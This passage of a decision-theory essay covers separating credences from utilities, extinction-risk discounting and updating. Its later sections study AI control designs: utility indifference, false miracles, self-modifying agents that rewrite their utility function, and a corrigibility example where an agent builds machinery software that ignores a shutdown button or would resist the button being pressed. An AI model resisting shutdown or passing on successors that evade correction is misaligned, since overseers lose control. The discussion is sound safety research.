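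This refutes the general claim, but not the claim restricted to agents who maximise expected utility with a single credence function and cannot influence which state is true.

Two other methods do apply to such an agent, but both assume that she accepts some probability from an outside source. Drèze's later paper describes a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. He may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that brings down his mast. Extra crew would make losing the mast less likely, so the archer's method can compare the value of money in the two storm states. But the crew can't affect whether the storm crosses his route. To compare the value of money with and without a storm, Drèze uses tomorrow's forecast, and assumes that the sailor accepts the weather office's probabilities for what it will report.

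In Drèze's numerical example, the forecast has an even chance of ruling out a storm, and the sailor's credence in meeting no storm is also one half. The forecast therefore settles whether he will meet a storm, and assuming that he accepts the office's probabilities comes close to assuming the credence we wanted to find.

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) infers more from an outside probability. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. Money would be worth more to her if he did, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. But he is in a drug trial, and she knows he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once we specify that he recovers, or that he doesn't, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets about the treatment reveal her credence in each case that he got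 the drug.

Suppose these bets show a credence of 0.6 that he got the drug if he recovers, and 0.3 if he doesn't. If p is her credence in his recovery, then:

0.6 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.5

So p is 2/3. By Bayes' rule, her credence that he recovers if he got the placebo is (2/3 × 0.4)/0.5, or about 0.53. Tsakas takes this as the credence she would have had without the trial. We can't rescale p to one half, because her credence that he got the drug would then be 0.45, and she knows the chance was 0.5.

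Unlike Drèze's original method, this one also works for facts that are already settled but unknown to the agent. It fails if she believes recovery is independent of treatment, or if the drug has side effects she cares about. Tsakas compares it to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Assuming that she does not care about the treatment, given his health, is much more plausible than assuming that she does not care about his health. But the former is still an assumption about her utilities, and her choices alone do not establish it.

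### When influence is not enough

Drèze believed that his method would identify an agent's credences if she could influence the probability of every state. Baccelli's paper on moral hazard gives a counterexample with three states. For illustration, suppose a manager can affect whether her firm fills a post from inside or outside, but not which of two outsiders it would choose. She thinks the two outsiders are equally likely to be chosen. Her influence lets her choose the value of p in the table, where u is the utility of some prize.

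| | Outsider A | Insider | Outsider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, first pair | p | 1 − 2p | p |
| Utility, first pair | u | u | u |
| Credence, second pair | p/2 | 1 − 2p | 3p/2 |
| Utility, second pair | 2u | u | 2u/3 |

Both pairs have the same product in every state, and each set of credences adds up to 1 whatever p is. The manager can change the probability of all three states, but an observer still can't tell whether she thinks the outsiders are equally likely or thinks B is three times as likely as A. The observer could tell only if the manager could also change the ratio of B's probability to A's.

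Baccelli also questions what we learn from the method when it works. Suppose another manager is deciding on a promotion, and our manager thinks it has an even chance if she says nothing. By recommending for or against it, she can move the probability anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Her bets may reveal this range, but an observer can't tell from them that she thinks the probability would be one half if she stayed out of it. Baccelli concludes that the method exchanges one identification problem for another.

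How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. The useful probabilities there are the doctor's credences in recovery given each treatment, which depend on the action. The objection is also weaker when the observer can see what the agent does, as with the archer's training.

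### Discounting as a risk or as a preference

Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. Suppose a planner discounts future people's welfare by 1 per cent a year, so that welfare t years from now has a weight of 0.99^t. She might think humanity has a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, in which case the weight is her credence that anyone will be alive to benefit. Or she might be certain that humanity will survive but care less about later years, which makes the weight part of her utility.

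Statewise rescaling turns one of these descriptions into the other, and both give the same value to any project that doesn't change the risk of extinction. A project that lowers welfare by 1 unit now and raises it by 2 units in 50 years is worth 2 × 0.605 − 1 = 0.21 under both. A constant stream of 1 unit a year, starting now, is worth 1/0.01 = 100 under both.

Suppose the planner could halve the risk of extinction. If the 1 per cent is a risk, it falls to 0.5 per cent and the stream is worth 1/0.005 = 200, so she should be willing to give up almost 100 units for the reduction. If the 1 per cent is a preference, there is no risk to reduce, and she should give up nothing. If her rate is half risk and half preference, halving the risk raises the value of the stream from about 100 to about 134.

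The zero of utility matters here as well. The figure of 200 is based on valuing a year without people at 0. While the risk was fixed, the planner's choices would have been the same whatever value we gave such years, but now that value partly determines how much she should give up to prevent extinction.

The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, discounted the welfare of future generations by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that a catastrophe such as a meteorite impact or a nuclear war would end humanity. Nicholas Stern, who led the review, rejected impatience as a reason to discount their welfare. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent.

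The economist William Nordhaus had used a rate that started at 3 per cent and fell to about 1 per cent over 300 years. Extinction risk alone cannot plausibly explain 3 per cent, since a constant annual risk of that size would give humanity less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century. Most of such a rate has to be a preference, which some philosophers and economists think is legitimate. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that the review ignored agent-relative ethics, on which people may give more weight to those who are closer to them. They trace this view to David Hume and think most of the public would share it. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that many discussions of the ethics of discounting contained serious analytical errors.

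If a policy on emissions doesn't affect the risk of extinction, its value at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent is the same whether the rate represents that risk or a preference for earlier benefits. If climate change could itself cause extinction, cutting emissions would also lower Stern's rate, because his rate represents the risk of extinction. The difference is greatest for a policy aimed at the risk itself, such as a programme to deflect asteroids. If the programme halved the total risk, the value of a constant stream of benefits would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 times the annual amount for Stern, but would not change for a planner who discounted at 0.1 per cent purely out of preference.

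## When the agent learns from evidence

Before she had any evidence, the founder who gave her venture a 10 per cent chance of success could equally have described herself as 90 per cent confident, provided she rescaled the utility of every option in both states. Learning from evidence might seem to show which description is right. A commenter under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a reason why people can't use wrong probabilities in real life: "You can no longer use evidence the same way."

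The objection is correct for someone who changes her credences but rescales only some of her utilities. But if she rescales all of them, and her acts do not influence the state, conditioning leads to the same choices under both descriptions.

### Why conditioning preserves the ranking

Suppose an agent observes some evidence e, and write L(s) for how likely e is in state s. By Bayes' rule, the old credence in each state becomes p(s) × L(s) / P(e), and the rescaled credence becomes q(s) × L(s) / Q(e), where P(e) and Q(e) are the two descriptions' prior credences in observing e. The evidence does not change the utilities. After the evidence, the expected utility of an act A under the rescaled pair is therefore:

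sum over all states s of (q(s) × L(s) / Q(e)) × (p(s) / q(s)) × u(A(s))
= (1 / Q(e)) × sum over all states s of p(s) × L(s) × u(A(s))
= (P(e) / Q(e)) × the expected utility of A under the old pair after e

The factor P(e) / Q(e) is positive and the same for every act, so the two pairs still rank all acts in the same order. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, credit this result to Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983).

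Suppose the founder gets evidence that is twice as likely if the venture will succeed as if it will fail. The table compares three versions of her, before and after the evidence. The last has a credence of 0.9 and a prize of 1, but her safe option is still worth 1 in both states.

| | Credence in success | Value of venture | Value of safe option | Choice after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, then 0.182 | 0.9, then 1.64 | 1, then 1 | venture |
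| Fully rescaled | 0.9, then 0.947 | 0.9, then 0.947 | 1, then 0.579 | venture |
| Partly rescaled | 0.9, then 0.947 | 0.9, then 0.947 | 1, then 1 | safe option |

After the evidence, the venture is worth 1.64 times as much as the safe option to both the original founder and the fully rescaled one. The partly rescaled founder wrongly stays with the safe option. Her mistake did not show before the evidence because all three versions took the safe option then.

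### The 164 per cent objection

The commenter is referring to the partly rescaled founder. Evidence favouring success by 2 to 1 should raise the venture's expected utility to 1.64, but because the prize is worth only 1, the founder would need a credence of 164 per cent. The commenter adds that this "probability" could go as high as 900 per cent, because certain success was originally worth 9.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the venture has to reach 1.64 on a scale where the safe option stays at 1. For the fully rescaled founder, the evidence mostly affects the safe option. Before the evidence, 0.9 of that option's value of 1 came from the failure state, which had credence 0.1 and utility 9. The evidence roughly halves her credence in failure, which lowers the safe option's value to 0.579, so she never needs a credence above 1.

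The partly rescaled founder will never prefer the venture, however strong the evidence, because even a certain prize of 1 would only equal the safe option. The original founder would invest on any evidence that favoured success by more than 9 to 8.

### Updating without credences

Since only the products of credence and utility affect the ranking, the founder can update those products directly. If the venture succeeds, the products are 0.9 for the venture and 0.1 for the safe option; if it fails, they are 0 and 0.9. The evidence doubles the products for success relative to those for failure, so the venture now scores 1.8 and the safe option 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The ratio is again 1.64, and the founder can calculate it without separating credence from utility.

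Wakker and Zank prove a general version of this for choices among sums of money, assuming that the agent prefers more money to less in every state that matters to her. The value of an act is a sum of contributions from different events, and evidence multiplies each contribution by a likelihood. They conclude that Bayesian updating depends less on prior probabilities than on the sure-thing principle, which allows the agent to add up separate contributions. Their theorem covers evidence that bears only on which of several hypotheses is true and doesn't change the agent's preferences within each hypothesis. They derive the likelihoods from her preferences before and after the evidence, and leave open when these likelihoods would match objective ones.

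### What information is worth

The founder might also have to decide whether to get evidence at all. Suppose a market test gives a good result with a probability of 0.8 if the venture will succeed and 0.4 if it will fail. Her best policy, meaning a rule that says what to do after each possible observation, is to invest after a good result and take the safe option after a bad one. The original founder expects a good result with a credence of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the rescaled founder with a credence of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. After a bad result, the safe option is worth 1 to the original founder and 2.33 to the rescaled one. The policy therefore has these values:

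Original: 0.44 × 1.64 + 0.56 × 1 = 1.28

Rescaled: 0.76 × 0.947 + 0.24 × 2.33 = 1.28

Without the test, both would take the safe option, worth 1, so the test is worth 0.28 to each. The two values always agree because the rescaled calculation weights each possible observation by Q(e), which cancels the Q(e) in the factor P(e) / Q(e). *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* defines the most an agent should pay for information as the price at which buying it is just as good as acting without it. That price is also the same under both descriptions, because paying it reduces what the agent receives in each state, and the utilities of those smaller amounts are rescaled too.

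The two descriptions give different probabilities for a good result, but a bet on the result would not reveal which is right. Suppose a bet gives a prize if the result is good. The original founder assigns the prize utility 1, so the bet is worth 0.44. The rescaled founder assigns the prize utility 1/9 if the venture will succeed and 9 if it will fail, so the bet is worth 0.72 × 1/9 + 0.04 × 9, which is also 0.44.

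An observer could learn more by watching how often people act on private information. Suppose many founders like this one take the test, and we see only whether each invests. If their credences match how often good results occur, about 44 per cent should invest under the original description and 76 per cent under the rescaled one. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) proves that such choice frequencies can identify both credences and state-dependent utilities. The observer needs either two groups, one strictly better informed than the other, or a single group and knowledge of how the signals relate to the states. Lu suggests using the method to detect biases in hiring, lending and medical advice.

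Tsakas calls the approach promising but notes that it may need a large dataset. In the founders' case, it also needs their credences to be accurate. If they are overconfident, they may expect a good result 76 per cent of the time when only 44 per cent of them get one and invest. We would then wrongly infer that their credence in success was modest.

### Two further cases

When the agent's act influences the state, the factor P(e) / Q(e) can vary from act to act, so the two rankings can differ after the agent learns e. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the example of a woman who takes a genetic test for a mutation that raises her risk of cancer before deciding whether to have preventive surgery. Suppose, for illustration, that after a positive result her credence in developing cancer is 0.6 without surgery and 0.1 with it. Cancer has a utility of 0, and staying healthy has a utility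 of 10 without surgery and 5 with it. The expected utility is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with surgery and 0.4 × 10 = 4 without it, so she has the operation.

Suppose we now halve her credence in cancer and double its utility, which stays at 0. We then divide the credences by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for no surgery and by 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 for surgery, so that they add up to 1 again. The values become 5.7 for no surgery and 4.7 for surgery, so with the rescaled credences and utilities she refuses the operation.

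In Jeffrey's theory, the two descriptions still agree after evidence, although a different argument shows it. Once the agent learns E, the desirability of a proposition A is V(A and E). Her new ranking of A and B is therefore her old ranking of "A and E" and "B and E", which the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation leaves unchanged. Her new credences do depend on the description:

P′(A given E) = P(A given E) × (c × V(A and E) + d) / (c × V(E) + d)

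Suppose the traveller at the fork learns that she is in the first world, where the left path leads to the splendid city. Her credence that she will go left is then 1/2 under her original pair and 3/4 (3/8 divided by 1/2) under the transformed pair. She prefers to go left under both.

### Compensating trial by trial

Learning does cause trouble if the agent attaches the compensation to the wrong thing. Suppose that each month an investor can either back a small venture, worth 20 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or take a safe option worth 1. She finds out whether the venture succeeded even if she didn't back it. Either 10 per cent of such ventures succeed or 90 per cent do, and her credence in the lower rate is 3/4. Her credence that the first venture will succeed is therefore 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.3.

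We can describe her as more optimistic by giving her a credence of 1/4 in the lower rate, which raises her credence in success in the first month to 0.7. The obvious way to compensate is to multiply the utility of anything she receives in a month by 3/7 if that month's venture succeeds and by 7/3 if it fails. This works in the first month, when the venture is worth 0.7 × 3/7 × 20 = 6 and the safe option is worth 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1, as they were under the original description.

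But after several years the investor will know the true rate. Suppose it is 10 per cent. Under the original description, the venture is now worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 and she should back it. Under the optimistic description, her credence in success has also fallen to 0.1, but her utilities still compensate for her earlier optimism. The venture is worth 0.1 × 3/7 × 20 = 0.86 and the safe option 0.1 × 3/7 + 0.9 × 7/3 = 2.14, so she refuses the venture. She acts like someone who thinks only one venture in 50 succeeds. Even after a single failure, she acts as if the next venture had a 7 per cent chance, whereas under the original description her credence would be 13 per cent.

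This does not contradict the proof, because a state has to include everything relevant that the agent is uncertain about, which here means the true rate as well as every month's result. Given the rate, both descriptions assign the same probability to any series of results, so the ratio p(s) / q(s) depends only on the rate. It equals 3 for the lower rate and 1/3 for the higher one. If we multiply all her utilities by these factors, the first venture is again worth 6 and the safe option 1. When she learns that the lower rate is true, the venture is worth 3 × 2 = 6 and the safe option 3, so she backs the venture. The factors now measure how much she cares about what happens in worlds with each rate, and they still apply after she learns the rate.

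A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* worked out when beliefs and utilities can replace each other. The commenter also attaches the compensation to whole possible worlds, so it still works after any number of independent experiments.

This distinction also applies to the second example in the post about April and Autumn. Bart buys bonds instead of stocks, either because he would hate to lose his retirement savings or because he grew up during a financial crash and overestimates the chance of a loss. According to the post, both explanations produce the same risk-averse behaviour. That may be true at first, but if Bart conditions on decades of returns, his overestimate should shrink, while his dislike of losing his savings need not. If he moved into stocks as the evidence came in, that would be some reason to think he had overestimated the chance of a loss. However, his behaviour would also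 fit a third explanation, that his prior credences were accurate but he cared more about how he fared in worlds where crashes are common.

The difference could be useful to Armstrong, who wanted to make an AI system act as if some event were more likely. Suppose the event is a fault that may occur each time the system runs. If we gave the system an exaggerated estimate of the fault rate, experience would correct the estimate. But if we doubled the system's utilities on every run with a fault, it would keep acting as if the odds of a fault were twice as high, however much it learned. A designer who wants lasting caution should therefore change the utilities run by run, but one who wants to imitate a mistaken belief should not.

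### Weights of zero

Statewise rescaling must not reduce a positive credence to zero, and learning gives another reason for this restriction. Once an agent gives a state zero credence, updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If the agent observes something that is possible only in states it has ruled out, it cannot use Bayes' rule at all, because the rule divides by the agent's prior credence in the observation, which is zero.

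An agent can also ignore a state because nothing it does there affects its utility. This is why the devastated husband's bets made him look certain that his wife would live. If she dies, a man who really had been certain would have no way to update his credences. The husband thought her chances were even, so he can condition on her death as usual. He will know that she has died and still have no preference between $100 and nothing.

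The control proposals that Armstrong discusses, utility indifference and false miracles, involve the same kind of indifference. They set a system's utilities to zero where X does not happen, so the system acts as if X were certain, even if its credence in X is only one in a million. If it then observes that X has not happened, its beliefs will be correct, but every act will have the same expected utility, so it will have no reason to prefer a careful act to a reckless one.

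A small positive factor would avoid this. If we divide the system's utilities by 1,000 where X does not happen, it acts as if the odds of X were 1,000 times higher. Once it has ruled X out, every utility that still matters has been divided by 1,000, so it ranks its acts as it would have without the change.

### Updating a set of credences

The proof that conditioning preserves the ranking assumes that the agent has one credence function, but an agent that follows maxmin expected utility has several and judges each act by the one least favourable to that act. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use a problem adapted from Daniel Ellsberg to show what can happen when such an agent learns.

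An urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent's credence in drawing a black ball is 1/3, but her credence in red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12, with yellow making up the rest. Winning a bet has a utility of 1.

| Bet | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 7/12 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

She prefers black to red when yellow loses, but red to black when yellow also wins. Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between black and red. If it is yellow, her choice doesn't affect what she gets, so her plans for the case where it isn't should be the same as before.

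If it isn't yellow and she conditions every credence function in her set, her credence in black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7 and her credence in red from 3/7 to 5/9. Black has the higher minimum, so she bets on black in both problems. In the problem where yellow also wins, she had planned to bet on red, so she ends up with "black or yellow", worth 7/12 beforehand, instead of "red or yellow", worth 2/3. She would therefore give up to 1/12 of a unit of utility to avoid learning the colour. An expected utility maximiser would never give up utility to avoid free information.

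Conditioning every function can also make two equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. All the functions in her set give black the same credence, so we can rescale by doubling her credence in black to 2/3 and halving her credences in red and yellow, then halving the utility of any prize for black and doubling the others. Before she learns anything, the two descriptions rank all bets alike. But suppose she learns that the ball isn't yellow, and a winning bet on red is now worth 1.1 on her original scale. Under the original description, red has a value of 1.1 × 3/7 = 0.47 and black 0.44, so she bets on red. Under the rescaled one, red has a value of 0.35 and black 0.38, so she bets on black. The choices differ because the factor P(e) / Q(e) is different for each credence function in the set. It is 0.74 for the function that gives red its lowest value and 0.86 for the one that gives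 black its lowest value.

Hanany and Klibanoff avoid the broken plans by having the agent condition only some of her credence functions, chosen so that her original plan is still the best. When yellow loses, she can keep those that give black a credence between 1/2 and 4/7 after the evidence. When yellow wins, she can keep those that give it a credence between 4/9 and 1/2. A credence of exactly 1/2 works in both problems. If she could also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red, the ranges would be 19/36 to 4/7 and 4/9 to 17/36, and no single credence would work in both.

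The range also depends on her utilities. Suppose a winning bet pays $36 and the hedge pays $19, so that her utility has so far been proportional to money. If she were a little more averse to risk, so that $19 had a utility of 0.55, the first range would start at 0.55 instead of 19/36 (about 0.53). Her prior credences and the evidence would be the same, but she could no longer keep some of the functions she could before.

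*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other theories of choice in which agents dislike unknown probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for calculating the updates, which again depend on the available options, the original plan, or both.

Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, the remaining choice between black and red is identical in the two problems. A critic may object that what yellow would have paid should no longer matter, and that an agent who considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both. Hanany and Klibanoff reply that no agent can reason this way and also keep to Ellsberg's preferences in both problems, so they give up this way of reasoning. They also show that their requirement is close to the strongest possible.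 No rule of this general type works if the agent must preserve her whole ranking of the available acts that pay the same when the ball is yellow, rather than only keep the act she planned on top.

Once the agent has made a plan, their rules do ensure that the same choice follows from the original and rescaled descriptions. Both descriptions rank policies in the same order before the evidence arrives, so they can support the same plan, and the rules require her to follow it. For an agent with a single credence function, Bayes' rule alone secures this agreement, and she doesn't need to consult her utilities to decide what to believe.

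## When the agent can change itself or build a successor

An artificial agent may be able to rewrite its own program or build another agent to act in its place. Two agents with equivalent pairs of credences and utilities choose the same successor if they are choosing between complete successors. But they may behave differently afterwards if both replace only their credences or only their utilities.

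### Choosing between complete successors

Suppose an agent cares about a successor only for what the successor will do. It can then treat each possible successor as a policy. Write W(s, π) for the expected utility, on the original scale, of having a successor with policy π in state s, averaged over the observations the successor might make there. If nobody can influence the state, the rescaled agent gives the policy this value:

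sum over all states s of q(s) × (p(s) / q(s)) × W(s, π)
= sum over all states s of p(s) × W(s, π)

The second line is the value the original agent gives the successor, so the two agents rank all successors alike. They also have the same policy, so each would value the other as a successor as much as a copy of itself.

The condition that nobody can influence the state has to cover the successor too, since the zero point of the utility scale matters again if the successor can influence it. The successor must also matter only through its policy. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) mentions an agent that swears to blow up any AI system with a certain kind of utility function. This threat would give an agent a reason to prefer one of two successors that have the same policy but different utilities.

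### Replacing only the credences

Agent B has a credence of 2/3 in some event X that nobody can influence. Agent C has a credence of 1/2 in X, but anything that happens if X is true has twice as much utility for C as for B. Suppose both can take a bet that, on B's scale, gains 3 if X is true and loses 4 if it is not:

B: 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 0.67

C: 1/2 × 6 − 1/2 × 4 = 1

Both agents take the bet, and they would agree about any other bet too. Each may now install a forecaster, a program that replaces its credences but not its utilities. Each agent thinks a good forecaster would report the same credence in X that it already has, so neither expects to lose anything by installing the forecaster.

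Suppose the forecaster reports 1/2. C behaves as before, but B now values the bet at 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 4 = −0.5 and refuses it. The table also shows what would happen if someone instead gave both agents B's utilities.

| | B acts as if the odds of X were | C acts as if the odds of X were |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| With a credence of 1/2 from the forecaster | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| With B's utilities and its own credence | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

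If B and C had conditioned on the report, they would have kept making the same choices, for example with credences of 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. But the forecaster replaces both credences with the same number, whatever they were before.

The example is consistent with the proof about successors because installing the forecaster is a different option for each agent. It gives B a successor with a credence of 1/2 and ordinary utilities, but it gives C a successor with the same credence and doubled utilities. If we offered both agents the same list of complete policies, they would make the same choice.

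B and C can even disagree about whether to install the forecaster. Suppose both know that it will report 2/3. B doesn't mind, because its choices won't change. C would then have a credence of 2/3 but keep its doubled utilities, so it would act as if the odds of X were 4 to 1. It would take a bet that gains 1 on B's scale if X is true and loses 3 otherwise, since 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 is positive. At present C values that bet at 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −0.5, so it has a reason to refuse the forecaster.

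C would be satisfied with a successor built like B as long as the successor's credences changed only by conditioning. But if C expects its successor to install a forecaster that will report 1/2, C should prefer a successor built like C, because a policy includes whatever the successor will do after changing itself.

### Why a false belief may not last

In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong worried that false beliefs may not be stable. Two systems, B and C, show one way this could happen. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 1/2 in X, and a designer wants a system that acts as if the odds were twice as high. The designer could build B, which falsely believes the odds are that high, or C, which has the accurate credence of 1/2 but altered utilities.

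B's false belief about X also makes it wrongly expect a good forecaster to agree with it. It therefore sees no danger in installing one, and might even give up resources for one with access to more data. Doing so would undo the designer's change. C can install the same forecaster and still act as the designer intended. It also has no similar reason to replace its utilities, because it would judge any replacement by its current ones.

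However, B's belief is unstable only because B does not foresee the report. If B knew the forecaster would report 1/2 but still thought 2/3 was right, it would expect to refuse good bets afterwards and would leave the forecaster alone. So when an agent can predict the effects of a change, a false belief can be as stable against that change as an altered utility function.

A false belief can also distort related beliefs. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong imagines an agent with a credence of zero that anyone ever assassinated President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the bodyguards home. After the shooting, it would have to believe that the films were fake and that the body belonged to a twin or an actor. As its attempts to expose the conspiracy failed, it would come to expect more evidence of an assassination, because such thorough conspirators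 would presumably keep fabricating it. Eventually it might decide that there had been no conspiracy, and that the gunman had missed just as Kennedy died of natural causes.

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 in a conspiracy and 1 in a billion in a miracle of this kind. If conspirators have a 90 per cent chance of successfully faking each piece of evidence, while the miracle would certainly produce all of it, the miracle becomes the more likely explanation after 132 pieces. By then the agent still has zero credence in the assassination, but it predicts the future almost exactly as everyone else does. A designer who hoped to control it permanently through its false belief would have failed.

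Changing the agent's utilities instead would not avoid the strange behaviour. Suppose an agent knows that someone assassinated Kennedy but cares only about worlds where nobody did. It would act like the agent with the false belief, because the only such worlds that fit the evidence contain a conspiracy or a miracle. To avoid this, the designer needs an event that would change the future without implying anything odd about the past.

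### False miracles

Armstrong's proposal of "false thermodynamic miracles" uses an event of this kind. A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas. There is a tiny chance that the random motion of the molecules will erase the signal and write another in its place, and the AI system can't make this any more likely. We give every world where it does not happen the same utility, C. If ε is the chance that it happens, the system's expected utility is:

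(1 − ε) × C + ε × (expected utility if the gas overwrites the signal)

The system's acts affect only the last factor, so however small ε is, the system acts as if the gas will certainly overwrite the signal, even though its beliefs remain accurate.

Suppose the wire leads to a second AI system, which switches on only if it receives a particular string of 100 binary digits, and we send that string. The first system knows that the string will almost certainly arrive. But if the gas overwrites the signal, the second system receives 100 random digits, which have a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching the string. The first system therefore plans for a world where the second one stays off.

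When the second system switches on, the first has to reverse its plans. It could foresee this, but it went ahead because it cares about almost none of the worlds where it has to reverse them. The only worlds it still cares about are those where the gas replaced the string with an identical one. It can't tell whether this has happened, so it still has a reason to prefer some acts to others.

In the Kennedy case, the agent that denied the assassination ended up with a strange view of the past and normal expectations about the future. With the false miracle, by contrast, the system's view of the past stays much as it was, but it acts on an unusual view of the future. Armstrong calls the point where random events break the connection between past and future a "scrambling point". He warns that such a design will go wrong if the system can see through the apparent randomness, because it would then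 connect the miracle with other facts about the past.

### Agents that keep their utilities

An agent that can rewrite itself might not keep its altered utilities. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can choose, along with each ordinary act, the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Whether the agent keeps its present utilities depends on how it evaluates the future.

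The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. Typing a certain command changes its utility function to one that gives every situation the maximum value of 1. Suppose the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 relative to the one before, so a constant utility of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that, by its original utility function, it averages 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring about its moves.

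A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. It values the change at 10 and carrying on at 6, so it types the command. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and accounts for how the change would affect its later moves. It values the change at 1, so it keeps playing chess. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will continue whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident.

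Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that are optimal by its original utility function. It may still modify itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. It may also adopt a policy that would do badly in situations it will never reach. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, so it is more useful to a designer who can't control which one the agent follows.

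The proof assumes that the agent knows how each modification would affect it, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made. The model does not include changes to beliefs directly, but replacing an agent's credences changes its policy, so we can apply the result to B. If B knew that the forecaster would report 1/2 and thought the report was wrong, B would refuse to install the forecaster, as the theorem implies. In the original example, B installed the forecaster because it was mistaken about the effect, and the theorem's assumptions rule out such mistakes.

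Real agents will often make such mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify, which is harmless for perfectly rational agents, can make the performance of less rational agents deteriorate exponentially. Armstrong's altered utilities may therefore be less secure in practice than the theorem suggests.

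Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even if we pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards preserving them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Abandoning a goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it, but once the agent has abandoned the goal, it no longer has any reason to pursue that goal.

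This argument does not undermine the theorem, because a realistic agent chooses while it still has the old goal and, by definition, judges the results by that goal. But the argument challenges the assumption that every rational agent must be realistic in this sense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent can have several final goals, and that one of them, such as respect for human preferences, might conflict with self-preservation. Even a realistic agent with that goal might similarly let people replace its utility function, because doing so would rank higher by its present utilities.

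### Indifference that successors do not inherit

An agent that judges its successors by its present utilities may still build ones that behave in ways its designers tried to prevent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) identifies this problem in a method based on Armstrong's utility indifference. The agent in the paper has a shutdown button, and its programmers want it neither to press the button nor to stop others from pressing it.

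In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has an ordinary utility function for when they have not pressed it and a shutdown utility function for when they have. If they press it, the agent also receives a correction, which depends on its first act:

correction = (expected ordinary utility if they do not press it) − (expected shutdown utility if they do)

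When we add this correction to the shutdown utility, the second term cancels out. The first act therefore has the same expected utility whether or not the programmers press the button, and this equals its expected ordinary utility if they do not. The agent still shuts down when they press the button, because the correction is already fixed by then. But it chooses its first act exactly as it would if it had only the ordinary utilities and believed nobody would press the button.

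Soares and colleagues then imagine the agent writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the software obey the button lowers ordinary utility by 0.01 units, and that the shutdown utility function assigns a disastrously low value to machinery that keeps running.

| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility, if not pressed | 9.99 | 10 |
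| Shutdown utility, if pressed | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction, if pressed | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total, if pressed | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. It would do the same however bad the disaster was and however little the safer software cost. We should expect the same from an agent that acts as if nobody will press the button, since it would see no point in preparing for a press.

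The result is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which implies that an agent's later policies will be optimal according to its current utility function. When that function includes the correction, a successor that ignores the button scores higher. The agent can therefore keep its utilities and still fail to pass on the shutdown behaviour.

We could make the agent care about the machinery by fixing the correction at 9.99 whatever the agent does. If the chance of a press were 1 per cent, the software that obeys the button would be worth 9.99 and the other software roughly zero. But like Armstrong's constant, a fixed correction stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent won a lottery, for example, it would try to prevent the programmers from pressing the button.

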